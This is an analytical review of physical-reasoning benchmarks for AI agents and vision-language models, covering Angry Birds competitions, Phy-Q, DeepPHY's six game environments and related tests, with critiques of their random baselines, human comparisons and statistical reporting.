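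Some models also get stuck within a run. In I-PHYRE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 20% of the levels by its second attempt and no more in the next eight. *New Evidence, Same Choice* reports that six open models often repeated an action even when new evidence should have led them to change it. Bakhtin and colleagues found a similar problem before VLMs, when their trained programs wasted attempts on near-identical placements. They recommended that future programs deliberately diversify their attempts.

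### When chance is a strong opponent

Random play is much more successful in I-PHYRE, where it solves 20.5% of the levels on the first attempt and 62.5% within ten. Only 5 of the 16 models do better within ten attempts. Over three runs, random play reaches 82.5%, and only o3 (87.5%) and o4-mini (85%) score higher.

o3 does better in I-PHYRE than in PHYRE, but by less than its raw scores suggest once chance is taken into account. It solves 81.67% of the levels in I-PHYRE, where Xu and colleagues describe the leading models' results as remarkable proficiency, and 23.06% in PHYRE. Yet it solves only 1.3 times as many levels as the random player in I-PHYRE, compared with three times as many in PHYRE. These ratios understate performance in an easy game, because no player can solve more than 100% of the levels. Measured as a share of the distance from chance to the ceiling, o3 covers 51% in I-PHYRE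 and about 25% in PHYRE, if the estimated 69% ceiling for PHYRE is right.

The human-normalised score uses human play instead of the ceiling:

human-normalised score = (score − random) / (human − random)

A normalised score of 0 means random play and 1 means human level. In the original *I-PHYRE*, 46 people had up to five attempts at each game and solved about 87% overall, with between 83% and 92% in each of the four groups of levels. Within five attempts, o3 solved 75% and the random player 50%, so o3's normalised score is (75 − 50)/(87 − 50), or about 0.68. Without the correction for chance, its score would be 75/87, or about 0.86.

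The comparison is rough because the people removed blocks while the game ran, whereas o3 had to write down every removal time in advance. Also, when human and random scores are close, a small change in either can greatly change the formula's result. The slingshot benchmark Phy-Q has a related measure, which Melnik and colleagues describe as inspired by human IQ scores.

### How much 34 levels can show

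In DeepPHY's Angry Birds, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 14 of 34 levels (41%). The human result was 22 levels, and the random player solved 6. If these levels are a sample of many similar ones, the 95% confidence intervals for the success rates (by Wilson's method) are about 26% to 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 48% to 79% for the human result, and 8% to 34% for the random player.

The model is thus eight levels above chance and eight below the human players, with a normalised score of 0.5. Its interval overlaps both of the others, but overlap alone doesn't prove that two players are equally good. A level-by-level comparison would be more informative, since all of them faced the same levels, but Xu and colleagues publish only the totals. If the human players solved all 14 of the model's levels and 8 more, equally good players would produce a split that one-sided less than 1% of the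 time. If the two had only 2 solved levels in common, equally good players would produce a gap of eight or more about one time in five.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the best of 16 models, and the top score in a group usually includes some luck. Repeated runs would show how much. Xu and colleagues write that they report results over three runs, but they don't give the variation between runs. Every Angry Birds success rate also corresponds to a whole number of levels out of 34, which would be unlikely if the rates were averages of three runs.

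Large benchmarks can have a similar problem. PHYRE's levels come from 25 templates, each of which produces 100 similar levels. When Bakhtin and colleagues tested programs on templates they had not trained on, the random player's AUCCESS ranged from 3.8% to 22.5% across ten test sets, because some templates are easier to solve by luck. Half of DeepPHY's 1,000 PHYRE levels come from a test set of this kind, so those 500 must come from about five templates. Treating all 1,000 levels as independent gives o3's 23.06% a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points either way, which is too narrow because levels from the same template are similar.

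### What to report alongside a score

A sound report includes a random player that uses the same commands and gets the same number of attempts and runs as the models. It should explain how that player chooses its actions, because "random" can mean many things when an action is a list of blocks and times.

Human players should also get the same images, controls, time and number of attempts as the models. DeepPHY's human scores for billiards and Angry Birds are averages for two of its co-authors, and those for Cut the Rope come from five crowdworkers. Xu and colleagues call these scores ballpark figures. AtariBench gives every run 30 seconds of play, so playing time, at least, doesn't affect the comparison.

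The ceiling is the best score that the commands allow. In the original *I-PHYRE*, the experimenters solved every level. Bakhtin and colleagues showed that a perfect choice among up to 100,000 actions solves every one-ball level in PHYRE. DeepPHY uses a coarser grid, so its ceiling has to be checked separately.

Evaluators should run each model several times and report the sampling temperature and a confidence interval for the score. When many levels share a template, they should compute the interval by resampling whole templates rather than single levels, because a hundred variations on one design are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

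## The case that Angry Birds measures physical reasoning

The researchers who turned Angry Birds into an AI test chose it because they think it poses the problems of acting in the physical world in an inexpensive, repeatable form. Unlike a chess program, which knows the exact position and every legal move, an Angry Birds player sees only a picture, with masses and friction hidden. The launch angle and power vary continuously, so Stephenson and colleagues point out that even a player who knew the physics exactly would have a potentially infinite number of shots to simulate. Each shot also rearranges the level for the next bird, so the best opening shot may kill no pigs.

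A robot clearing a table has similar difficulties. It can see the plates but not their exact weight, it can push or grip them in countless ways, and a bad first move changes the pile it still has to clear. Stephenson and colleagues argue that a machine may be dangerous to people if it can't estimate the consequences of its actions from what it perceives. *AI Birds* (Wolter, Haase and Kirsch, 2023) adds a practical reason for using a game. Most laboratories can't afford versatile robots, and those that have them use different machines, which makes their results hard to compare.

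If the argument is right, a program that plays unfamiliar levels well must be able to reason about physics. More than a decade of competitions and purpose-built levels provide evidence on whether this is true.

### The AIBIRDS competition

*AIBIRDS* (Renz, 2015) gives the competition's goal as an agent that plays at least as well as the best human players. In 2017, ten agents played knock-out rounds, each with eight new levels and a 30-minute limit. They could replay levels in any order, and only their best score on each solved level counted. Points depended on the damage done and the birds left over. The organisers supplied a vision program and software that calculated a flat and a high trajectory to any pig.

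Six of the agents were heuristic, meaning they chose between strategies their developers had written, such as hitting the block that holds up a structure. Two rebuilt the level in their own physics engines and tested shots there. The other two used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial, error and reward.

Eagle's Wing, a heuristic agent, won the 2017 final against IHSEV, a simulating agent, by 355,700 points to 275,110. IHSEV had been the best agent in the quarter-finals and semi-finals. It had also lost the 2016 final to a heuristic agent, BamBirds, after outscoring it in both earlier rounds. Wolter and colleagues, who develop BamBirds, attribute this pattern to the harder levels in the finals, where small errors in an estimated mass or position matter more because large structures collapse almost chaotically. Stephenson and colleagues are more cautious about the 2017 result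 and think that swapping the levels of the last two rounds might have changed the winner.

Scores on the original game's levels, which entrants could practise on, were a poor guide to competition results. AngryBNU, one of the reinforcement learning agents, scored 1.38 million points on 42 of these levels and zero in the competition. The organisers' "naive" agent, which fires at a randomly chosen pig, scored 1.44 million on the same 42 levels and outscored six of the ten entrants, including IHSEV. A high score on the original levels is therefore weak evidence of physical reasoning.

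After the main contest, the best agents play new levels against people attending the conference. Half of the human players beat the best agent in 2013, and a third did in 2014. In 2015 and 2016, the winning agent ranked among the top eighth of the human players. The organisers made the levels much harder for 2017, and 44 of the 45 people beat every agent. The best human score was 178,290 and the best agent's was 73,540. Wolter and colleagues write that agents have not even defeated average human players. That fits the 2017 result but not the results from 2014 to 2016, and the reason seems to be that the 2017 levels were harder.

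The harder levels often need a first shot that isn't obvious. In one level from the 2017 quarter-finals, the player has to destroy wooden supports so that stone blocks fall and expose the pig. Stephenson and colleagues consider this easy for people, but none of the agents solved it. Most aimed at pigs or explosives and took the best immediate shot without considering the remaining birds.

In the 2021 final, the latest for which Wolter and colleagues give scores, BamBirds lost by 168,290 points to 257,330 against Agent X, a copy of its own 2019 version set to explore more. The University of Bamberg's *BamBirds are vice champions* credits Daniel Lutalo of the Australian National University with finding BamBirds' weakness. BamBirds had beaten Agent X by 312,910 to 270,200 one round earlier, so a single match is weak evidence of which agent reasons better.

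In a 2016 survey of AI experts, the median forecast was that agents would outperform people in three years. *Angry AI Birds* (2022) quotes the organisers as saying that no agent based on deep learning had yet reached a semi-final. AIhub's *Utilizing generative adversarial networks for stable structure generation in Angry Birds* (November 2023) still described human-level play as out of reach, partly because developers had too few varied levels for training.

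### Separating the physical skills

A competition level usually mixes several kinds of physics, so a failure doesn't tell the developer what the agent lacks. Xue, Pinto and colleagues (2021), in *Hi-Phy*, therefore built 65 level templates that each target one of 15 skills, and arranged the skills in a hierarchy:

- Level one is about the immediate effect of a force. The agent has to learn whether a hit will move an object, destroy it or leave it in place.
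- Level two is about how a moved object travels, which may be by rolling, falling, sliding or bouncing.
- Level three has nine skills that build on these, such as comparing weights, finding a structure's weak point and choosing the right moment.

The evidence that difficulty rises through the hierarchy is mixed. People failed more often, needed more tries and thought for longer at each higher level. A random player passed 5.24% of its attempts at level one, 4.85% at level two and 2.66% at level three, so the first two levels were almost equally hard for it. A reinforcement learning agent learned level one faster at first, but after 15,000 practice attempts per template it passed 57% at level one and 59% at level two. Rising difficulty also would not prove that an agent needs the lower skills to acquire the higher ones.

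The same team dropped the hierarchy in its next benchmark but kept the skills, which it renamed scenarios. *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence* (Xue, Pinto and colleagues, 2021) describes 75 templates, with two to eight for each scenario. The table gives one solution from each scenario.

| Scenario | Example of a solution |
|---|---|
| 1. Single force | Hit the pig directly |
| 2. Multiple forces | Hit the same pig with several birds |
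| 3. Rolling | Roll a round block into a pig that the bird can't reach |
| 4. Falling | Drop a block onto the pig |
| 5. Sliding | Push a square block along the ground into the pig |
| 6. Bouncing | Bounce the bird off a platform |
| 7. Relative weight | Choose the small ball, because the big one is too heavy to roll to the pig |
| 8. Relative height | Topple the shorter pillar, because the taller one won't let its load drop through the gap |
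| 9. Relative width | Shoot at the upper opening, because the bird doesn't fit through the lower one |
| 10. Shape difference | Break a triangular support, which frees a ball that a square support would still hold |
| 11. Non-greedy actions | Kill the single pig first, because killing the other two releases a ball that seals its entrance |
| 12. Structural analysis | Hit the one point where the structure gives way |
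| 13. Clearing paths | Move a block with the first bird so that a ball can roll through |
| 14. Adequate timing | Destroy a prop after one ball has passed it and before the next arrives |
| 15. Manoeuvring | Make the blue bird split early enough to reach two separate pigs |

A generator produces 100 levels from each template, or 7,500 in all. It shifts the template's objects within set ranges and adds other objects as distractions. The designers wrote constraints for each template, for example that a bird must not be able to reach a certain pig directly.

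To help them aim, agents can use a trajectory planner, and people see the bird's path on the screen. Xue and colleagues compare the problem of aiming to snooker, where a player may plan the right shot and then miss it. They want a player who understands the rule to pass on the first attempt, and they criticise PHYRE for requiring trial and error even from players who know what to do.

### Familiar templates and new ones

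The benchmark separates two kinds of generalisation. For local generalisation, an agent trains on 80 levels of a template and is tested on the other 20, where the objects are in different positions but the solution is essentially the same. For broad generalisation, it trains on some templates of a scenario and is tested on others. In the bouncing scenario, for instance, it might train on bouncing a bird off a sloping surface into a pouch and be tested on bouncing one off flat ground. PHYRE also tests agents on new templates, but doesn't ensure that the training levels contain the physical rule that the test requires.

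Four reinforcement learning agents did much better on familiar templates than on new ones. On familiar templates, the two that received a symbolic list of objects passed about 33% of the levels, and the two that received screenshots passed about 24%. The former AIBIRDS champions BamBirds, Eagle's Wing and Datalab, which had no training on these levels, passed 14% or 15%. On new templates, the learning agents passed 9% to 14%, and the champions' rate was almost twice as high.

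Xue and colleagues conclude that the learning agents exploited statistical patterns instead of learning the physical rules. The drop supports this, though the agents had only two or three training templates in most scenarios and one in the timing scenario. A person brings years of experience with falling and rolling objects to the same task. The result is good evidence that these agents hadn't learned the physical rules, but it can't show whether similar agents would learn them from hundreds of templates.

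### The Phy-Q score

The score compares an agent with people and with a random player. It leaves out the first two scenarios, because with the trajectory planner an agent can pass them just by shooting at the pig. For each of the other 13, Xue and colleagues take the agent's pass rate P_agent, the average human pass rate P_human and the standard deviation σ_human, which measures how much people differ from one another:

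Z_agent = average over scenarios 3 to 15 of (P_agent − P_human) / σ_human

Phy-Q score = 100 + 100 × Z_agent / |Z_random|

An average person scores 100 and the random player scores 0. The factor 100/|Z_random| is 13.58, so the random player is about 7.4 human standard deviations below the human average. The score is a version of the human-normalised score, multiplied by 100, that gives more weight to scenarios in which people's pass rates vary less. If the standard deviation of people's pass rates is 10 percentage points in one scenario and 30 in another, the same improvement raises an agent's score three times as much in the first.

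The human results come from 20 volunteers who were not experienced players. They had up to five attempts at each level and passed almost all of the levels, averaging 1.86 attempts and 24 seconds of thinking per level. They had the most trouble with levels where the greedy shot fails. The relative weight scenario had the highest failure rate after five attempts, although the volunteers spent only an average amount of time thinking about it. Xue and colleagues suspect that the volunteers were overconfident in a wrong first idea.

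BamBirds was the highest-scoring agent, with a score of 14, which is 6.3 human standard deviations below the average person. Eagle's Wing scored 12 and Datalab 7. Eagle's Wing passed more levels than BamBirds in the 13 scenarios (11.4% against 10.2%) but ranked lower because of the weighting. Two of the learning agents overtook Datalab, so part of the champions' lead on new templates had come from the two scenarios that need only a direct hit.

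The clearest evidence for the benchmark's design comes from Pig Shooter, an agent that only shoots at pigs. It passed more of the new templates across all 15 scenarios than any learning agent, but its Phy-Q score was −2, slightly worse than random play. The naive agent that does so well on the original levels uses much the same method.

Xue and colleagues also ran the four heuristic agents on levels from the 2021 competition. BamBirds passed 27% of its plays, Eagle's Wing and Datalab 20% each, and Pig Shooter none. With total points as a tie-breaker, the agents rank in the same order as on Phy-Q. Xue and colleagues infer that the benchmark represents the competition well, but four agents would fall into the same order by chance one time in 24, and Pig Shooter's last place was easy to predict.

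### A language model on Phy-Q

*LangBirds* applies a large language model to the benchmark. The agent reasons in two stages, modelled on how people approach physics puzzles, and explains its decisions in ordinary language. The design is meant to avoid both the hand-written knowledge that heuristic agents need and the practice data that learning agents need. In the paper's comparison, the agent outperformed several reinforcement learning and heuristic agents.

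The abstract reports this ranking without a margin. Since the best agent in the original Phy-Q results scored 14, a new agent could beat every agent in those results and still be far below human level. The developers also judged the model's stated reasons to be reasonable. These reasons make its play easier to inspect, but the model can give a sensible explanation for a shot that worked by luck.

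### When the physics changes without warning

The designers' argument relies on hidden physical quantities, but in the ordinary game those quantities are constant, so a developer can estimate them once and build them into the agent. The BamBirds team did this when it fitted the parameters of its small physics simulator to the game. An agent tuned this way may need only information about how this game behaves.

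Novelty research tests for that by changing the game without telling the agent, and AIBIRDS has added a competition track for it. If the designer halves gravity, a shot that used to hit its target flies twice as far. An agent with a fixed table of angles will keep missing, while one that compares each flight with its prediction can correct its aim after one bird. BamBirds can do this to a limited extent, because it traces each flight and adjusts its estimates of the slingshot's position and the scale of the scene. A change in the friction between blocks would be harder to notice, because it has no visible effect until a block slides.

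*The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) proposes using qualitative physics to calculate how hard a given change is to detect. In an experiment, the calculated difficulty agreed with how hard human players found the changes to spot. The method helps designers choose fair tests, but the experiment did not test agents. Most of the direct evidence on over-tuned agents, such as AngryBNU's zero, still comes from unfamiliar levels rather than unfamiliar physics.

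### Rules of thumb, lucky shots and the aiming aid

The success of heuristic agents casts doubt on the claim that good play requires physical reasoning. Datalab and Eagle's Wing had the highest pass rates in the rolling scenario because their developers had included a rule about round objects. BamBirds led in the falling and path-clearing scenarios because it identifies which blocks support or protect others. In these cases, the score reflects which physics the developers thought to include.

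Xue and colleagues discourage agents with rules that apply only to Angry Birds. But they point out that none of the agents' developers had seen the Phy-Q levels, and they take the agents' success as a sign that simple physical rules generalise well. This is reasonable, because a rule such as "remove the support and the load will fall" is physical knowledge, whoever supplied it. It also means that a score measures the knowledge in the whole system and can't show whether the agent worked anything out for itself.

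Repeated attempts can hide the difference between foreseeing a shot's outcome and learning it by trial and error. Wolter and colleagues describe a level with a blue bird, then a yellow one, and a pig behind two wooden pillars. The yellow bird can break through both pillars, but the blue one can break only one, and then falling stones make the level unsolvable. The player therefore has to waste the blue bird. BamBirds can't foresee this. It tries firing the blue bird at the pillars, fails, rules out that shot and eventually fires the blue bird at a stone to little effect, then wins with the yellow bird. A table of results would list the level as solved, as it would for a person who saw the trap at once.

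Generated levels may also have solutions that their designers did not intend. The constraints on each template should prevent the obvious ones, and judging by Pig Shooter's score, they seem to. But random shots still pass a few per cent of the time, and the pass rate doesn't show whether they used the intended solution. Xue and colleagues could check this by trying every launch angle. Their learning agents choose from 180 angles, and the game runs at up to 50 times normal speed. If a shot normally takes ten seconds, testing every angle as the first shot on all 7,500 levels would take one machine about 75 hours. Someone would then have to look at how the successful shots worked.

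Xue and colleagues defend Phy-Q's aiming aid on the grounds that people have imprecise physical intuitions and need practice to aim well, so without it a miss could mean either bad reasoning or a bad shot. They take the low number of human attempts as proof that the aided task requires little dexterity. But Angry Birds was originally proposed as a test because it poses the problems of acting in the real world, and carrying out a plan precisely is one of them. The aid therefore makes Phy-Q better than the competition at isolating reasoning, but somewhat less like acting in the real world. DeepPHY leaves aiming to the model, so the Angry Birds scores that Xu and colleagues report for vision-language models reflect aim as well as reasoning.

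## The case that models can describe physics but not act on it

Xu and colleagues think the DeepPHY scores show that the models' understanding of physics is largely descriptive. In their view, a model can describe what should happen in a scene but can't find the command that would make it happen. If they are right, a model could do well on written physics problems and still play these games badly.

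The DeepPHY scores can't show whether the models of late 2026 have the same weakness, because the newest models tested date from June 2025. Xu and colleagues write that they tested 17 models, but their tables list 16 and a random player. DeepPHY came out in August 2025, and the version published at the AAAI conference in March 2026 kept the same results. Xu and colleagues ran the games again for *ICPRL*, but only with models from the same period.

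### Six environments and their scores

In Kinetix, the model controls motors and thrusters to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. The motors turn parts such as wheels and the joints of a robotic arm. The game has 74 handmade levels: 10 small, 24 medium and 40 large.

In I-PHYRE, the goal is to drop every red ball into a hole by removing grey blocks at the right moments. Blue blocks, springs and sticks move when something hits them or when their support disappears.

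In Cut the Rope, the player has to get a piece of candy into a monster's mouth. Bubbles lift the candy, air cushions push it, and some pins shoot out a new rope when the candy comes near. Each level also has three stars to collect.

The table gives the best result in each environment when the model wrote only a command. The billiards row leaves out GPT-4o-mini's repeated shot.

| Environment | Best model | Random player | People |
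|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | 23.1% (o3) | 7.6% | Not tested |
| I-PHYRE | 81.7% (o3) | 62.5% | About 87% in the original study, with five attempts |
| Kinetix | 26.9% (o3) | 21.4% | Not tested |
| Pooltool (billiards) | 75.0% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 48.0% | 100% |
| Angry Birds | 41.2% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 17.6% | 64.7% |
| Cut the Rope | 26.1% (Claude 4.0 Opus) | 11.4% | 41.4% |

Xu and colleagues describe a vast gap between models and people in Angry Birds and Cut the Rope. In Cut the Rope, Claude 4.0 Opus solved 23 of 88 levels, compared with 10 for the random player and an average of 36.4 for the five crowdworkers. The model's score was about halfway between chance and human play, as in Angry Birds.

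Star counts in Cut the Rope are better evidence of weak control, because collecting stars means steering the candy along a particular path. The crowdworkers collected all three stars on 23.4 levels on average, while the best model by this measure, o3, did so on 7. Xu and colleagues don't say whether the crowdworkers played from paused screenshots, like the models, or in the normal way, which makes the comparison less firm.

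In Kinetix, o3 solved about four more levels than the random player, nearly three of them among the ten small levels. On the medium levels, both scored 40.28%. The best models thus showed little sign that they could coordinate several motors, but these scores alone don't show whether they understood what the motors would do.

### Predicting first, then acting

Xu and colleagues used two prompts. The direct prompt asks only for a command, while the prediction prompt also asks the model to describe what its action will change in the scene. The prediction prompt might help a model that has useful physical knowledge but doesn't apply it when choosing an action. For example, a model that predicted the ball would roll the wrong way could choose a different cell.

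Results for both prompts were published for four of the six environments. The next table shows how many of the 16 models had a higher or lower success rate when they had to predict.

| Environment | Higher with prediction | Lower with prediction | Median change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | 4 | 12 | −0.9 |
| I-PHYRE | 3 | 13 | −6.7 |
| Kinetix, with labels | 7 | 9 | −0.2 |
| Pooltool | 11 | 5 | +5.8 |

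The prediction prompt did the clearest harm in I-PHYRE, where o3 fell from 81.7% to 76.7% and Claude 4.0 Opus from 71.7% to 51.3%, though Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 58.3% to 67.5%. In PHYRE, most models scored slightly lower with the prompt, but Claude 4.0 Sonnet rose from 2.5% to 12.9%. Xu and colleagues write that in billiards the prompt did not significantly improve most models and often made them worse. Their own figures show that 11 of the 16 models did better, but billiards scores depend so much on luck that the gains mean little.

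Their explanation is that a model already at its limit is overloaded when it has to plan and describe at once, so its planning suffers. They think underdeveloped world models add to the problem. A later experiment makes it unlikely that overload is the full explanation. In *ICPRL*, Xu and colleagues had a model propose actions, then used a separate call to an untrained model to rate each action's chance of success, so the proposing model had no extra work. Final success rates still fell in all six environments for all four models they tested this way. Poor predictions would explain that drop better than overload would.

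The experiment also partly tests whether the rule against writing anything except the command lowered GPT-4o's scores. The prediction prompt gave it some room to write, but its score still fell from 11.9% to 8.4% in PHYRE and from 53.3% to 45.8% in I-PHYRE. However, writing a required description is different from being free to work out a calculation, so the rule may still have lowered its scores.

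### The robotic arm that kept its command

The main example of the gap comes from Claude 4.0 Sonnet playing Kinetix with the prediction prompt. The scene contains a robotic arm and a green object. Xu and colleagues show three of the commands the model gave during the level:

1. The first prediction is that the arm will swing right as its base turns clockwise, while the other joints unfold and extend it down towards the green object. The command is `[1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0]`.
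2. By the fifth command, the prediction is that the arm will extend, turn right and bring its end closer to the green object. The command is the same.
3. At the twelfth, the prediction is that the base will turn clockwise and the segments will uncurl towards the green object. The command is `[1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1]`.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the model can describe the outcome it wants but can't produce the control signal for it. The example shows a model failing to change course, but it's weaker evidence that the model understood the physics.

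The descriptions are much less exact than the commands. "The arm will extend towards the green object" fits many of the 324 possible commands, and it leaves out the force, the speed and what happens on contact. The green object has to touch the blue shape and avoid the red one, but none of the three predictions mentions either shape. A model could write all three without knowing how to finish the level.

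The predictions also read like statements of intent. In the published example, the prediction comes before the command, and Xu and colleagues call such texts descriptions of the desired outcome. A billiards player who announces "the ball will go into the corner pocket" has named a goal. To show a grasp of the physics, the player would have to say where the ball will go after a given stroke, including a bad one.

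Repeating a command isn't always a mistake either. Each command runs the motors for only a short time, so an arm that has to swing a long way may need the same one several times. The command numbers are also ambiguous, because the prompt defines 1 as positive rotation and 2 as negative without specifying which is clockwise. That could explain a wrong first command, but it is unlikely to explain a wrong twelfth one, since by then the model had seen what its earlier commands did.

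The command also doesn't fit the format Xu and colleagues describe. They say a level has at most four motors and two thrusters, and a thruster accepts only 0 or 1. The fifth of the six numbers should therefore control a thruster, where a 2 would have no meaning. Either the model kept breaking the format or the paper's description of it is incomplete. A sample command in the paper's overview figure has a 2 in the same position, which suggests the description is incomplete.

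In a second, more telling example, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly predicted that its first command would move the object up and to the right, towards the target. It then repeated the command, although the object was now in a different position and already moving, and the object hit an obstacle. This is an error of control, but it could equally show a failure to predict, because a model that had correctly predicted the second move would have foreseen the collision.

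Two examples can't establish how often models describe a scene correctly and then act wrongly. Measuring that would require scoring the models' predictions as well as their actions, and Xu and colleagues scored only the actions. For Angry Birds and Cut the Rope, they published results only for the direct prompt, so the games with the largest measured gaps between models and people provide no evidence about description.

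Other tests suggest that models are weak at prediction itself. *IPR-1* (2025), which covers more than 1,000 games and includes the newer GPT-5, attributes the failures of reasoning-based models partly to a lack of forward prediction. A much smaller model trained on the games beat GPT-5 overall. *PhysVista* (October 2026) tests models with questions about real and AI-generated videos, so they don't have to act. It reports that models recognize what the videos show well but understand the physics incompletely. If models also fall short when they only have to answer questions, trouble with acting can't fully explain their failures.

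### A perfect score at billiards

Xu and colleagues attribute the high billiards scores to brute force, writing that the models consistently used maximum power along the most direct path to a pocket. But GPT-4o-mini repeated a medium-speed shot, which doesn't fit that description.

Xu and colleagues were looking for control of the cue ball. A good player uses spin to leave it in a convenient place for the next shot. They found no model that planned this way, and even side spin was rare. GPT-4o-mini could score 100% without this skill because it only had to pot the 9-ball within 15 shots.

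The other figures for fixed play show how much depended on luck. With the prediction prompt, GPT-4o-mini won exactly 50% of its games, in two shots on average. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the same result with the direct prompt, but won all of its games with the prediction prompt, in 14 shots on average. Two win rates of exactly 50% would be unlikely over a hundred or more separate games. They would make sense if the games within a run were identical, so that a fixed shot won all of them in one run and none in another.

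GPT-4o-mini's average supports the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues write that it won on the eighth shot every time, but the published average is 7.50, which would fit an even split between wins on the seventh and eighth shots. Its perfect score may therefore come from only two different games.

Xu and colleagues marked these scores as misleading and contrasted them with those of models that won by varying their shots. But varying shots doesn't prove understanding, since the random player also wins many games that way. Starting every game from a different layout would be a better safeguard, because a shot that works by accident on one table would fail on most others.

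### What else could produce a wrong command

The argument that models can describe physics but not act on it depends on ruling out other causes of failure, above all poor perception. Xu and colleagues say that their labels do this, but the pigs and structures in Angry Birds are unlabelled. They also weaken their claim by attributing the models' poor performance in Cut the Rope to the most basic level of perception, citing the models' trouble with counting ropes.

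Kinetix is the only environment where they ran the levels both with and without labels. They report that labels helped on the small levels and often hurt on the harder ones, and suggest that the extra marks became a distraction. But a player that picks its commands at random, which labels can't affect, scored 31.3% on the medium levels without labels and 40.3% with them, a difference of nine percentage points by chance. With the direct prompt, only 4 of the 16 models changed by more than that on the medium levels, two upwards and two downwards. The experiment is too noisy to show whether seeing the parts clearly made a difference.

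Xu and colleagues write that the models' main weakness in Angry Birds is foreseeing how a structure will collapse, rather than judging trajectories. But their prompt lets the model write only the angle and power, so nobody knows which block it was aiming at. If a bird flies over a tower, the model may have chosen the wrong target, or chosen the right one and misjudged the arc. Asking for the intended target with each shot would distinguish these errors.

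Coarse controls, such as PHYRE's grid and the full-strength motors in Kinetix, could explain some of the failures, but not those in Angry Birds, where the model can aim finely enough.

In Cut the Rope, the instructions themselves contain a physics error. Xu and colleagues advise the model that cutting a rope at the peak of a swing gives the greatest horizontal distance. At the peak, the candy is at rest for an instant, so it falls straight down. Suppose it hangs on a one-metre rope and swings out to 45 degrees. If the player cuts the rope at the peak, the candy lands 0.71 metres to the side of the pin. At the lowest point of the swing, it is moving sideways at

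v = √(2g(1 − cos 45°)) ≈ 2.4 metres per second

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the player cuts the rope there and the candy falls two metres, it takes about 0.64 seconds to land and travels about 1.5 metres sideways, more than twice as far. A model that understood the swing would have had to ignore the advice. The error does no harm on levels that need a straight drop, so its effect on the scores is hard to estimate, but it makes Cut the Rope a poor place to look for a gap between what models know and what they do.

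### Why I-PHYRE went so much better than PHYRE

o3's 81.7% in I-PHYRE is awkward for the view that models can't act on their knowledge, because the model has to write its whole plan in advance. Xu and colleagues explain the result by saying that a structured, sequential puzzle draws on the models' strengths in logic and sequences. In that case, the weakness is narrower than a general inability to turn knowledge into action.

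Part of the difference is that I-PHYRE is easier to solve by accident, as the random player's scores show. In the original *I-PHYRE* study, a random agent scored 977.6 points in the game "support", slightly more than the 976.0 average of the human players' best scores. Other games are much harder. In "seesaw", the human average was 436, and none of the study's trained agents solved it.

The form of the answer also differs. In I-PHYRE, the model chooses among at most six removable blocks, already numbered in the picture. In PHYRE, it has to choose an empty spot for a new ball, set the ball's size and predict what it will hit.

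Timing remains a challenge in I-PHYRE. The original study compared failed games from three types of reinforcement learning agent with the experimenters' best solutions. In 48% to 68% of the failures, depending on the type, the agent acted in the right order but at the wrong times. *IPHYRE*, a poster on the same work by Li, Wu and colleagues, adds that GPT-4 also failed to grasp timing. GPT-4's average scores correspond to about three solved games out of 40. In DeepPHY, o3 solved 39% on its first attempt. The two tests used different prompts and inputs, so the comparison is inexact, but such a large difference is a reason not to assume that one generation of models' failures are permanent.

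Numbered choices can't fully explain o3's success in I-PHYRE, because Cut the Rope has them too. In both games the model names an object and decides how long to wait, yet o3 solved only 18.2% of the Cut the Rope levels. That score is 23% of the way from chance to human performance, compared with about 68% in I-PHYRE after five attempts. I-PHYRE has plain shapes instead of cartoon graphics, and the models may also have received the exact position of every object as numbers. Running I-PHYRE once with only the picture and once with only the numbers would show how much of o3's success depended on not having to locate objects in the picture.

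## The case that models fail at seeing, not at physics

A model that fails a level from a screenshot may still solve it when given a written list of where everything is. *Knowing Is Not Seeing. Limits of Physical Problem Solving in VLMs* tested this on 28 levels of a physics puzzle game designed for people. People and models had four attempts at each level. People passed 61% of the levels on average, or about 17. The best model without a text version of the game state solved 9. Gemini 3 Pro solved 23 when given the state as JSON, in which a ball might appear as `{"type": "ball", "x": 120, "y": 80, "radius": 12}`.

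The comparison changes how the scene is presented but keeps the levels, goal and physics the same. A model that couldn't predict how objects roll, fall and tip over would gain little from a list of positions. Luck is also an unlikely explanation. Even if the two sets of solved levels overlapped as little as possible, with 19 solved only with the JSON and 5 only without it, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if the JSON made no difference.

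Gemini 3 Pro also does badly on purely visual tests. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, it scored 49.7% on a set of basic visual tasks, the highest of any model tested, while adults scored 94.1%.

There are two reasons for caution. Gemini 3 Pro with the JSON was the only entry to beat the human average. If weaker models also had the JSON, knowing where objects were was not enough for them to do the same. The JSON may also have included hidden quantities such as mass and friction, in which case part of the gain came from extra information and is not evidence about the model's vision.

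### Good plans and missed clicks

Triebel and colleagues' work on The Incredible Machine 2 shows in more detail where seeing goes wrong, because they scored each stage separately. The table gives their May 2026 results in per cent.

| Model | Naming and locating objects | Knowing their properties | Predicting events | Manipulating parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.2 | 78.2 | 46.9 | 5.8 |
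| GPT-5 mini | 25.0 | 75.5 | 43.9 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 28.5 | 60.9 | 23.8 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5 VL 7B | 25.5 | 35.6 | 17.4 | 12.9 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 18.9 | 31.4 | 13.9 | 14.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini showed the most knowledge of the objects but were the worst at moving them. Triebel and colleagues call them "Blind Strategists". Both produced sensible plans, which included using the small handles that flip or stretch a part, but then clicked in the wrong place. Gemini sometimes wrote that it would correct a click and then gave the same coordinates again. UI-TARS and Qwen2.5 clicked accurately but got stuck in loops, and UI-TARS sometimes kept going after it had succeeded and ruined its own solution.

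The first column doesn't show this contrast clearly because it mixes naming with locating. UI-TARS also scores low there partly because it can only draw points, not boxes.

Triebel and colleagues noticed that Gemini and GPT-5 mini rounded their box coordinates to the nearest ten, on a scale where the whole image is 1,000 units wide. This moves each edge of a box by at most 5 units, so a box around a part 40 units wide and 40 high would still share at least 56% of its area with the correct one. But the models' boxes overlapped the parts very poorly, so unless most of the parts were tiny, rounding wasn't the main problem and the models were also misjudging positions.

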